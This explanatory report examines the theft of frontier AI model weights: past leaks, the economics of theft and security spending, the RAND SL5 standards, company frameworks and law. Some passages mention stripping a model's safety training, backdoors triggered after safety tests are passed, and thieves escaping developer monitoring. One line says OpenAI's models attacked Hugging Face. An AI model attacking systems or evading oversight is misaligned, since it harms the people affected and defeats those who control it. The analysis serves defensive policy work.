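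In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells software for generating stories and images, said that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files that circulated online afterwards included the weights of its image model. This was a theft of weights, but NovelAI was far from a frontier developer.

No break-in was needed to leak Meta's LLaMA weights, because Meta had already given copies to many people outside the company. In February 2023, it began sending the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone published them on the internet forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta went on to publish the weights of later Llama models itself, which suggests that it did not regard the leak as a disaster.

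In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said Mistral had made the model so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. Haste may therefore have contributed to the leak. Mistral already had better models when this one leaked.

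So the finding holds if it refers to someone breaking into a frontier developer and taking the weights of a model the developer was keeping to itself. It also appears to hold through December 2026. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral claims to have reached weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI deny losing any in the other cases. But most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they can only report thefts they have noticed.

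The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence that few have happened if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose there have been *k* thefts, each with an independent probability *s* of becoming public. The chance that all of them are still secret is (1 − *s*)^*k*. If *k* is three and *s* is 80%, that chance is less than 1%, so the lack of confirmed cases would be good evidence that few thefts had happened. If *s* is only 20%, the chance is about half.

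Thefts of model weights by criminals are probably more likely to become known than thefts by states. A criminal who steals weights has to sell them, demand a ransom or use them, and each of these risks attention. An intelligence service can run the model in its own data centre and tell nobody. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not routinely stealing frontier weights, but much weaker evidence that states are not.

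### Thefts missing from the record

The table is missing incidents that victims never noticed or kept quiet about. It includes the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only because the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI had told its employees in April 2023, but according to the newspaper, executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners.

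More recent cases became public faster. Hacktron announced its break-in 55 days after it happened, and the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest about two weeks after OpenAI found the device. But because these cases involved researchers who wanted publicity and prosecutors who had to file charges in court, they do not show that companies now disclose a theft faster when nobody outside knows about it.

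Incidents missing from the public record are probably worse on average than the known ones. Researchers publish their successes, and anyone who looks can find a mistake such as an open database, but a skilled thief tries to leave no trace. The record therefore likely overrepresents embarrassing mistakes and underrepresents serious thefts, which makes it a poor basis for estimating total losses.

Bengio and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. The wait could be particularly long for weight theft, because the best-executed thefts might never produce public data.

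### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

The table has two rows for each year from 2023 to 2025, counting the two xAI keys as one, and four for 2026. The increase comes from the rows for Hacktron and Cathedral, whose researchers the companies had invited to look for flaws.

With numbers this small, chance also affects the yearly count. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of two a year, about one year in seven will have four or more even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

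A larger and more reliable count would still be hard to interpret. The expected number of public incidents in a year is

public incidents = *N* × *r* × *s*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the average number of incidents at each company and *s* is the share that become public. The table below uses invented values.

| Situation | Companies | Incidents per company | Share made public | Public incidents in a year |
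|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.4 | 50% | 2 |
| More companies, each as secure as before | 40 | 0.4 | 50% | 8 |
| More companies, each twice as secure, with full disclosure | 40 | 0.2 | 100% | 8 |
| The same companies, each much less secure | 10 | 1.6 | 50% | 8 |

Public incidents rise from two to eight in all three later situations. The typical company is as secure as before in one, twice as secure in another, and four times as likely to suffer an incident in the last. Someone who saw only the increase in public incidents could not tell which situation had occurred.

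People who think security isn't keeping up with growth can reply that the total number of incidents matters more than the rate. In the second situation, 40 companies suffer 16 incidents a year, including those that stay secret, compared with four among 10 companies in the first. If investment created the other 30 companies, it also created 12 incidents, even though no company became careless. This supports the claim that investment creates security risks, but not the stronger claim that companies are failing to keep up, which depends on *r*.

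The total also gives every incident equal weight, so a leaked list of business contacts would count as much as a stolen copy of a frontier model. If the 30 new companies hold little that a competitor could not download for free, their 12 incidents may matter less than a single incident at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Repeated tests would measure *r* better than news reports do. Every year, a government body or independent firm could give equally skilled teams the same time and budget to attack each frontier developer, and record how far they get. Hacktron and Cathedral have shown that outsiders can run such tests against both leading companies. But they used different methods, chose their own targets and each published a success. Nobody knows how many other teams tried and failed, so these two cases don't show whether the companies are becoming easier or harder to break into.

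## What a theft gains the thief and costs everyone else

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model, so the known break-ins are little help in estimating what such a theft would cost. Any estimate has to start from what each party could gain or lose. The thief gets a model without paying to develop it. The developer may lose revenue, reputation and market value, and the public bears any harm done with the model. These sums can be very different. For example, a gang might earn $1 million by selling a model to someone who then does billions of dollars of damage with it.

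### What the thief saves

The thief's gain is roughly:

gain = development cost avoided + value of the lead − cost of hardware to run the model − cost of the theft itself

Development costs have risen a lot since RAND collected its estimates for 2023 models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion by August 2025. Developers also pay for research, including failed experiments. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. That sum covers several models and excludes researchers' pay, so it is only a rough guide, but developing one leading model in 2026 probably cost billions of dollars.

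A theft saves the thief only what it would otherwise have spent to get an equally good model, not the full cost of developing the original. Suppose a rival developer could build such a model in four months for $500 million by distilling the original, starting from an open model and doing some research of its own. Theft then saves it $500 million and four months, even if the original cost $3 billion. A criminal gang would never have trained a frontier model, so it avoids no development cost and gains only what it can earn by selling or using the weights.

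A developer whose model is stolen would keep some of its advantage over a competitor that serves the stolen copy. The competitor still needs chips to serve each customer, and it cannot openly sell the model in countries where the owner can sue. Customers also pay for reliable service and for access to the next model, which the thief doesn't have. Jain and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the competitor could serve the model at "negligible marginal cost" and that this would eliminate the developer's advantage entirely.

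### How quickly the lead loses value

A stolen model gives the thief a lead only until something as good is available another way. For a business, that lead may last a few weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 by late July 2026, and in September it introduced Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less per task. Anyone selling access to a stolen Opus 5 would then have been competing with a newer, cheaper product.

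A developer can also lose its lead to rivals without a theft. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, according to thezvi, who thought it had regained the lead with Opus 5.5.

The table shows how much a lead might be worth to a thief who gains $50 million for each week it lasts. Both the weekly gain and the longest lead are invented. Weeks run from the model's release, or from its first internal use if the developer never releases it.

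| When the thief has the model running | Lead ends after 8 weeks (a better model is on sale) | Lead ends after 17 weeks (an open model is as good) | Lead ends after 40 weeks (nobody else has such a model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | $200 million | $650 million | $1.8 billion |
| Week 12 | Nothing | $250 million | $1.4 billion |

An eight-week delay eliminates the shortest lead but less than a quarter of the longest. Limits on outgoing data and other defences that only slow a thief down are therefore more useful for models that the developer will soon replace than for a model that will stay ahead for most of a year.

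Even a short lead can justify an attack. The rival in the earlier example saves $500 million. If it has the model running by week four and would otherwise have waited for an open model, it also gains $650 million from the lead. RAND assumes that a leading state-backed group spends at most $10 million of its own on a routine operation. At that price, the rival's government could fail 49 times out of 50 and still gain more than it spent, not counting the risk of sanctions or retaliation.

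### Why an unreleased model may be worth more

Delaney and Acharya argue that a country close behind the leaders cannot overtake them by stealing models already on sale. It would have to steal internal models, which developers test and use for months before releasing them. Stealing such a model gives the thief the same early access. The thief's targets are also less prepared, because the companies and agencies that might defend against the model's abilities may not know it exists.

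A model that can do AI research may be worth even more, because its results outlast it. Suppose a stolen model lets a rival's researchers work 20% faster. After a year they have done 14.4 months of work. They keep the extra 2.4 months of progress even if the stolen model is obsolete by then, because they use the methods they discovered in their own models.

Anthropic apparently thinks that models that help build their successors will decide which company wins. According to thezvi, it makes these models the core of its business plan in its prospectus and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not build them. But a company selling shares has a reason to make its plan sound important. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also points out that AI cannot yet improve itself in this way without people.

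Delaney and Acharya argue that if China stole a model able to automate research, its energy supply and willingness to build could shift the global balance of technological power. Whether that happens depends on how much of the research is thinking and how much is running experiments. A stolen model can suggest thousands of experiments, but running them takes compute. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $5.93 billion on compute for research and training. Cheap electricity would not help China run those experiments if it could not get enough chips.

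### How many chips a thief needs

A thief needs far fewer chips to use a model for a narrow purpose. The open model Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five servers with eight chips each have 3.2 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model. At roughly $300,000 each, the servers cost about $1.5 million. A state that wanted a model of this size to search a few hundred programs for security flaws could run several copies for less than the price of a fighter aircraft.

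Serving a model to the public is much more expensive. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on it in half a year and still could not meet demand. A thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to as many people would need a comparable amount of hardware. In China, the thief would have to buy restricted chips from smugglers or use less efficient local ones. Chips used to serve the stolen model also could not be used to train the thief's own models.

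Export controls on chips therefore protect a developer's business better than they protect the public from a hostile intelligence service. They limit some dangerous uses, such as running thousands of copies of a stolen model as researchers. But a state that wants to use the model to break into a power company's network needs only a few machines, and smugglers probably took far more chips into China in 2024 alone than those machines would require.

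### What the company loses

A developer whose model is stolen can still sell it, so its revenue falls only if customers leave. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If a theft had cost it 5% of its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, it would have lost about $850 million in sales, or roughly $720 million after subtracting what it would have saved on serving customers.

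The true loss could be higher, because Anthropic would find it hard to cut its costs. Most of its customers pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Customers can spend less by sending fewer requests, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for the chips.

Reputation matters most with large customers. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Many of them trust the company with their code and documents. A theft of model weights would not expose those files, but customers might reasonably wonder whether the intruder had taken them too.

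The company would also have to check whether the intruder had changed anything. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which as few as 100 altered training examples were enough to manipulate a model's behaviour, and 2024 experiments that produced models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. A developer that could not rule out such tampering might have to return to an older checkpoint and repeat weeks of training.

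Investors would also react to a theft. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in its shares would cost shareholders about $15 billion. Adding this to the other losses would count the same lost profits twice, since a share price already reflects the profits investors expect. But the size of the figure shows how much the estimate depends on whether a theft would slow the company's growth for a few months or permanently.

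Nobody knows which is more likely. Some companies whose weights leaked, such as Meta and Mistral, soon had better models or were giving theirs away. Another, NovelAI, was small and private. None of these cases shows how customers and investors would react if someone stole a listed company's best model.

### What everyone else loses

The public stands to lose most from what the thief does with the model. A thief can remove its safeguards cheaply. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He also thinks people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. A government that steals a model because it fears falling behind may skip precautions the original developer would have taken.

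The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, according to NDTV Profit. A few of the attempts succeeded. The group did this without stolen weights, through Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could see what it was doing. If the group had run a stolen copy on its own servers, the victims might have been the first to notice.

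The harm from a theft includes only what would not have happened without it. If an open model released in March could have helped with the same attack, stealing a better one in April added little harm. If the stolen model finds security flaws that no available model could find for another four months, the theft caused the attacks that exploit those flaws in the meantime. Some of these attacks, such as copying a country's diplomatic messages, do damage that later fixes cannot undo.

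It is harder to put a dollar value on lost national advantage. American officials treat a lead in AI as a benefit to the whole country, and on this view, when China steals a developer's model, other Americans lose too. But China gains part of what the United States loses, so someone who gives equal weight to both countries would count only the net harm, such as a greater risk of war or a more reckless AI race. Some people might even benefit from a theft, since customers who bought the stolen model cheaply would save money at the developer's expense.

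A theft could also hurt other AI companies. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A theft that led to a deadly attack would probably count as such an incident. Rivals might also win some of the victim's customers, so they could gain or lose overall.

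### How much a company should spend on security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a piece of information if it considers only its own losses. Their model starts with three numbers:

- *t*, the probability that someone attacks
- *v*, the probability that the attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security
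- *λ*, the company's loss if it does

If the chance of an attack is 50%, the chance of success is 20% and the loss is $5 billion, the company can expect to lose *tvλ* = $500 million on average. Spending an amount *z* on security reduces the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company's net benefit is then

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *tλ* − *z*

The company should keep spending on protection until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

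Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money eliminates the risk. The company in their model cares only about its average loss, so it would accept a 1% chance of losing $100 million as readily as a certain loss of $1 million. They also assume that security spending makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not change how many people try. The model covers a single period and a single threat.

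"The Economics of Information Security Investment" examines two families of formulas for how spending reduces risk, *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1). Here *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without the spending, *S* is the probability after a company spends *z*, and the constants *α* and *β* measure how much protection the money buys. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the spending, because the first dollars remove much of the risk and leave less for later ones to remove. The best amount is often well below that limit. If *β* is 1 in the first formula, for example, it is never more than 25% of the expected loss.

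Some information is too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In the second family of formulas, the best amount to spend on security first rises with vulnerability and then falls, eventually to zero. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, which so many people may know about that monitoring them all costs more than secrecy is worth. The same can be true of algorithmic insights, so a developer might do better to concentrate on protecting its weights and a few unpublished methods than to guard every idea its researchers discuss.

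### An invented example

Suppose a developer's yearly chance of having its best model stolen is

*p* = 0.10/(1 + 0.05*z*)

where *z* is its yearly spending on security in millions of dollars. With no spending, the chance is 10%. Spending $20 million halves it. The numbers are invented, but the formula belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with *β* equal to 1.

If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, it minimises its total cost by spending $80 million on security, which leaves a 2% risk of theft. The theft might also cost other people $15 billion, for example because there is a 3% chance that the thief causes $500 billion of damage. The total loss would then be $20 billion, and the best amount to spend would be $180 million, which leaves a 1% risk.

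| Yearly spending | Risk of theft | Company's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Spending plus company's loss | Spending plus everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $500 million | $2 billion | $500 million | $2 billion |
| $80 million | 2% | $100 million | $400 million | $180 million | $480 million |
| $180 million | 1% | $50 million | $200 million | $230 million | $380 million |

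Spending the extra $100 million would save everyone together $200 million, but it would save the company only $50 million, so its managers have a sound commercial reason to refuse. A company can therefore manage its own risks well and still leave the public with twice the risk it should.

With this formula, the risk the company chooses is too high by a factor of √(total loss/company's loss). If the total loss were $500 billion, 100 times the company's own, the best spending would be $980 million, which would reduce the risk to 0.2%, a tenth of what the company would accept. How much the company underspends therefore depends mostly on the external cost, which is the number people know least about.

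The same formula helps explain why people disagree about whether growth pays for protection. Write *p₀* for the risk with no spending (10% here) and *L* for the company's loss in millions of dollars. At the best level of spending, the remaining risk is

*p* = √(*p₀*/(0.05*L*))

Suppose the company grows until a theft would cost it $20 billion instead of $5 billion. If attackers try no harder than before, the company should spend $180 million, and its risk falls from 2% to 1%. But its expected loss still doubles, from $100 million to $200 million, because it has more to lose. If its growth makes attackers try hard enough to raise *p₀* to 40%, the company should spend $380 million to keep its risk at 2%, and its expected loss quadruples to $400 million.

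So growth makes a theft less likely if attackers' chances rise more slowly than the value of what they could take, but it probably still increases expected losses. Growth may pay for enough protection to reduce the risk, as some people argue, but others are right that protection doesn't keep up with the potential damage.

### Where the model fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every formula consistent with their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it does not. He constructed examples in which a company should spend up to almost 50% of its expected loss, or almost 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. In these examples, a finite sum removes nearly all the risk, so the company has good reason to spend nearly that much.

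The limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Security at frontier developers may not work that way. A half-built isolated network protects little, because an intruder can use any connection that remains. The last $10 million spent on the network could remove more risk than the first $100 million.

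Attackers also react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies* extends the model to an attacker who weighs costs and benefits before choosing how much to spend. Better security at an AI company can make each attempt more likely to fail, and it may also deter some attackers from trying, in which case the simple model understates the value of security. Or it may send them to a less protected competitor. The company might then spend too much from the public's point of view, since part of its money only moves the theft elsewhere.

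Attacks may also come in bursts rather than independently, because one successful method can inspire others. For example, hackers may reuse a newly discovered flaw against many companies. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to this pattern.

Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and this is its most important limit for frontier AI. The model treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, but most governments would pay much more to avoid the former. Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that the loss in the model is the loss to the firm. Adding external costs, as in the example above, corrects that omission but does not make the model suitable for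 catastrophic losses.

### What it would take to justify the strongest protection

Ladish thinks developers' own incentives may be enough to get them to SL3 on RAND's scale, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. Delaney and Acharya agree, and argue that SL5 would be too expensive for any single company. The ratings reported in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, are consistent with this view.

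Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that he had no precise estimate. Anthropic's running costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate a third would be roughly $11 billion a year. If spending that much reduced the yearly risk of theft by nine percentage points, it would pay for itself only if a theft cost the company more than about $120 billion, or 8% of its value at the offer price. A loss that large is possible if the theft let a rival overtake the company permanently, but the loss would be far smaller if the company lost only a few customers.

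Ladish's fraction is probably too high for a company as large as Anthropic is now, because much of the cost of security does not grow with revenue. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would also cover $11 billion a year for more than a decade, so the security is not literally "prohibitively expensive." Slower research is the harder problem, because money can't fully make up for it. Ladish, Delaney and Acharya all worry that a company that isolates its systems will fall behind one that doesn't.

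Some security work also benefits competitors. If OpenAI pays to fix a flaw in a free software library, Anthropic and Google are safer too, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Gekker and colleagues' list of things that need public money includes protections that no company can justify commercially.

But aligning a company's incentives with the public's would not guarantee that the company could prevent theft. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft. The US government had a strong incentive to protect the designs, which according to him cost more than $50 billion to develop, and China still stole many of them. Its hackers broke into less secure contractors and used that access to reach others.

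### How investors could make underspending worse

Shareholders have *limited liability*, so they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a young cloud company hosts a frontier model whose theft would cost $20 billion in total. If the company's owners have $4 billion at stake, they can ignore the other $16 billion. Under the formula in the invented example, they would spend about $69 million on security instead of $180 million.

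Limited liability matters more for small suppliers than for Anthropic, which has enough cash to pay a $20 billion claim. It also matters only if the law holds a company responsible for what a thief does with its model. Otherwise, the company can ignore the harm whether or not its shareholders have limited liability.

Competition for market share probably has a larger effect. Venture funds make most of their money from a few very successful companies, so they often prefer a company to take risks if this improves its chance of leading the market. Suppose the leader will be worth $50 billion, and several months of security work would reduce a company's chance of becoming the leader from 20% to 17%. The delay would cost investors $1.5 billion on average. If the work also cut the risk of a $5 billion theft by five percentage points, it would save them only $250 million on average, so they would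 lose money by insisting on it.

These numbers are invented. A planned share listing can also give a company a reason to hurry. Anthropic filed its first, confidential papers for a share sale in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts argued that listing first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two large AI listings at once. A company in that position has a reason to release impressive models before the sale and to avoid anything that slows it down.

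Anthropic's behaviour that spring does not fit this explanation well, because the company was still finishing its largest known security effort around the time it filed. OpenAI's pauses also fell in months when it could have been preparing its own listing. A coming share sale may even encourage security work, because a break-in just before it would be very expensive. But OpenAI acted only after its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack explains its decisions better than the listing does.

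### Whether investors, lenders and insurers push the other way

Investors with billions of dollars in a company have a reason to ask how well it protects its main asset, and a public listing gives them more information. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. CBS News reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that states might steal the company's models, that someone might get a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders might pressure its employees.

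This is weak evidence of scrutiny. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors who read a warning that theft is possible do not learn how likely it is or what the company spends to prevent it, so they cannot easily reward a company that is more secure than its competitors.

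Shareholders may also lack the power to demand changes. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to TheWrap, so outside shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. This could help security if the founders care more about it than investors do, since investors could not force them to cut it. It would weaken security if the founders were more impatient than investors.

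Lenders may be more cautious than shareholders because they get back only the loan and interest, however much a successful risky strategy raises the value of the shares. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's debt that it can convert into shares, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing. It also runs machines that hold Anthropic's models, so if someone stole the models, it could lose money both as a lender and as a host. But because Amazon can convert the debt, it would also share in Anthropic's success, which gives it less reason for caution than an ordinary lender.

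Insurers could reward companies for good security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) describes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers might offer more coverage to companies that took preventive measures, and lower premiums to those that protected themselves better. For frontier models, an insurer would have to set premiums without any confirmed thefts to learn from. A company with full coverage might also become less careful, unless the insurer could inspect its defences.

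Even a well-priced policy would cover only the losses the company is responsible for. In the invented example, an insurer that knew all the numbers would encourage the company to spend $80 million, because the other $15 billion of losses would fall on people the insurer does not cover.

There is little direct evidence on which of these pressures is strongest. Measuring the effect of venture funding would require comparing security at venture-funded developers with security at similar companies funded in other ways, such as Google, which pays for its AI largely from profits. The companies do not publish comparable security budgets, and they differ in so many other ways that a simple comparison could mislead. The case that investors make underspending on security worse is strongest for small suppliers with little to lose and tight deadlines. For Anthropic and OpenAI, competition between the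 companies is probably a greater obstacle to security than their investors are, since it would push them to hurry even if revenue covered all their spending.

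## Who should pay for stronger protection, and what the law requires

A developer that adopts much stronger security on its own pays the full bill and slows its research, while the public gets much of the benefit. Companies could promise to pay anyway, or the law could require them to. Governments could pay part of the bill, and customers and investors could refuse to deal with companies whose security falls short. How realistic each option is depends on what the protection involves.

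### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is a first draft of requirements for SL5, RAND's highest security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force and covers only measures that a company would have to start years in advance. The table compares the draft with RAND's 2024 list for SL4.

| | SL4 | SL5 (draft standard) |
|---|---|---|
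| Buildings | More guards than at SL3, and no unauthorised devices near the machines | Sealed, radio-shielded rooms, normally windowless, with double-door entrances that admit one person at a time |
| Hardware | Audited code on every device, and special-purpose hardware on every outside connection | AI chips that can lock out the computer they sit in, encrypt traffic between themselves and resist tampering |
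| Staff | A stronger programme against insiders, with occasional tests of employees' integrity | Five tiers of vetting, and at least two people with top clearance present in the secure area |
| Network | A hardware limit on outgoing data, and a delay so that staff can review sensitive actions | No connection to outside networks, and extra isolation for the weights |

The shielding is there because electronic equipment gives off radio waves that vary with the data inside it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo write that the researcher Van Eck published a way to read these waves in 1985, but states had used the technique since the Second World War. They also describe a $180 USB cable that takes over any computer it is plugged into. The cable contains its own radio, so an attacker can use it to control a machine that has no network connection. Isolation therefore also requires strict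 control over what people carry into the room.

Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves" inside the isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Staff have to use encrypted drives to move anything too large for that connection.

This could rule out training one model at several sites, because the chips have to combine their results far too often for a courier to carry them. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange results once a day. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

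Researchers could not write and run code freely inside an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. The draft allows quicker experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network. This would preserve some of the trial and error that research depends on, but not for work that needs direct access to the weights.

Two parts of the draft depend on technology that companies cannot yet buy. The first needs chips that can isolate their memory without the host computer's processor, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on it. The second requires companies to screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

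RAND's own list for SL5 would also restrict how the company operates. The model would have to take the same time over every answer, so that no one could learn about its workings from response times. Software could come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. If the service failed, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, even while customers waited.

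### How long it would take and what it would cost

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work for SL5 might take years. Jeffrey Ladish said in a talk that year, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the research and development might take five years. In May 2025, Thiergart wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The target in the March 2026 draft is 2028 or 2029, so the date has moved back slightly, if at all.

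The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would prepare the buildings and chips now and accept the restrictions on daily work only when a model justified them. This is cheaper than operating at SL5 from the start, but companies would still have to pay for shielded buildings they might never need.

Waiting to add stronger protection may cost more. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is built, and that some cannot be added later. Anthropic's suppliers have agreed to provide capacity into the 2030s, so many of the sites they are designing today will hold the models that SL5 is meant to protect.

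Nobody has published a reliable price for stronger protection. Lahav and Nevo reported that many developers worried about the cost of SL3 and above, but that researchers had made only preliminary estimates. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, later estimated in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that full-scale SL5 sites would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. If the cost is $30 billion, that is about 4% of what Anthropic has promised its largest suppliers of compute, but it would be a far larger burden for a company with less capital.

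Delays caused by security work are expensive too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the life of the site. If the cost rises in proportion to the site's size and the length of the delay, a three-month delay for shielding and inspections at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.25 billion. Carnegie studied delays from permits and grid connections, not security, but the owner loses the same income whatever the cause.

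### Progress on designs

The task force had about 40 people in May 2025 and now has a technical group of 100 and a separate group of executives. The security chiefs of OpenAI and the specialised cloud provider Fluidstack contributed to the draft, as did Anthropic's deputy security chief. The draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so their involvement shows interest but does not commit them to building anything.

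In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, but it has since become more optimistic about part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes sites for running finished models that would resist advanced state attackers and "can be built today with proven technologies". The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, uses devices that let data travel in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

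The two judgements are compatible because the newer design covers only inference at purpose-built sites, which RAND recommends for national security and emergencies. A developer also has to protect training and research, where staff need much more flexible access. The design is still a useful answer to Thiergart's 2025 doubt about whether inference could continue at SL5, and governments could build it before anyone solves the harder problems.

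The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that if developers continue on their present path, they will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. If so, their models will become most worth stealing before the strongest protection is ready.

### What companies have promised

Most leading developers have published *safety frameworks*, policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Few include a commitment to protect against states. In his IFP essay, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. He also wrote that OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security commitment, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly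 more likely.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, which includes security against theft, the median was 21%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may protect its models better or worse than its framework describes.

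The same study gives some reason to think that companies could promise more. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each issue would score 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor has already accepted each of those commitments, so it is hard to argue that they are all impractical.

Companies can change such promises, as Anthropic has. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers it plans for, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if its safeguards, including security, were inadequate for the model it was building. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry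 should do.

This version is a weaker commitment, because Anthropic can now continue in the situation where stopping would hurt it most. But it also requires regular risk reports, which help outsiders judge the company. In one of them, Anthropic admits that it cannot stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

The main objection to relying on promises is that a company can rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Defenders can reply that people can at least see when a company weakens a written promise, and that lawmakers have started to make such promises enforceable.

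### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that cover how frontier developers protect their models. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in training.

| Law | Who has the security duty | Duty | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
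| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
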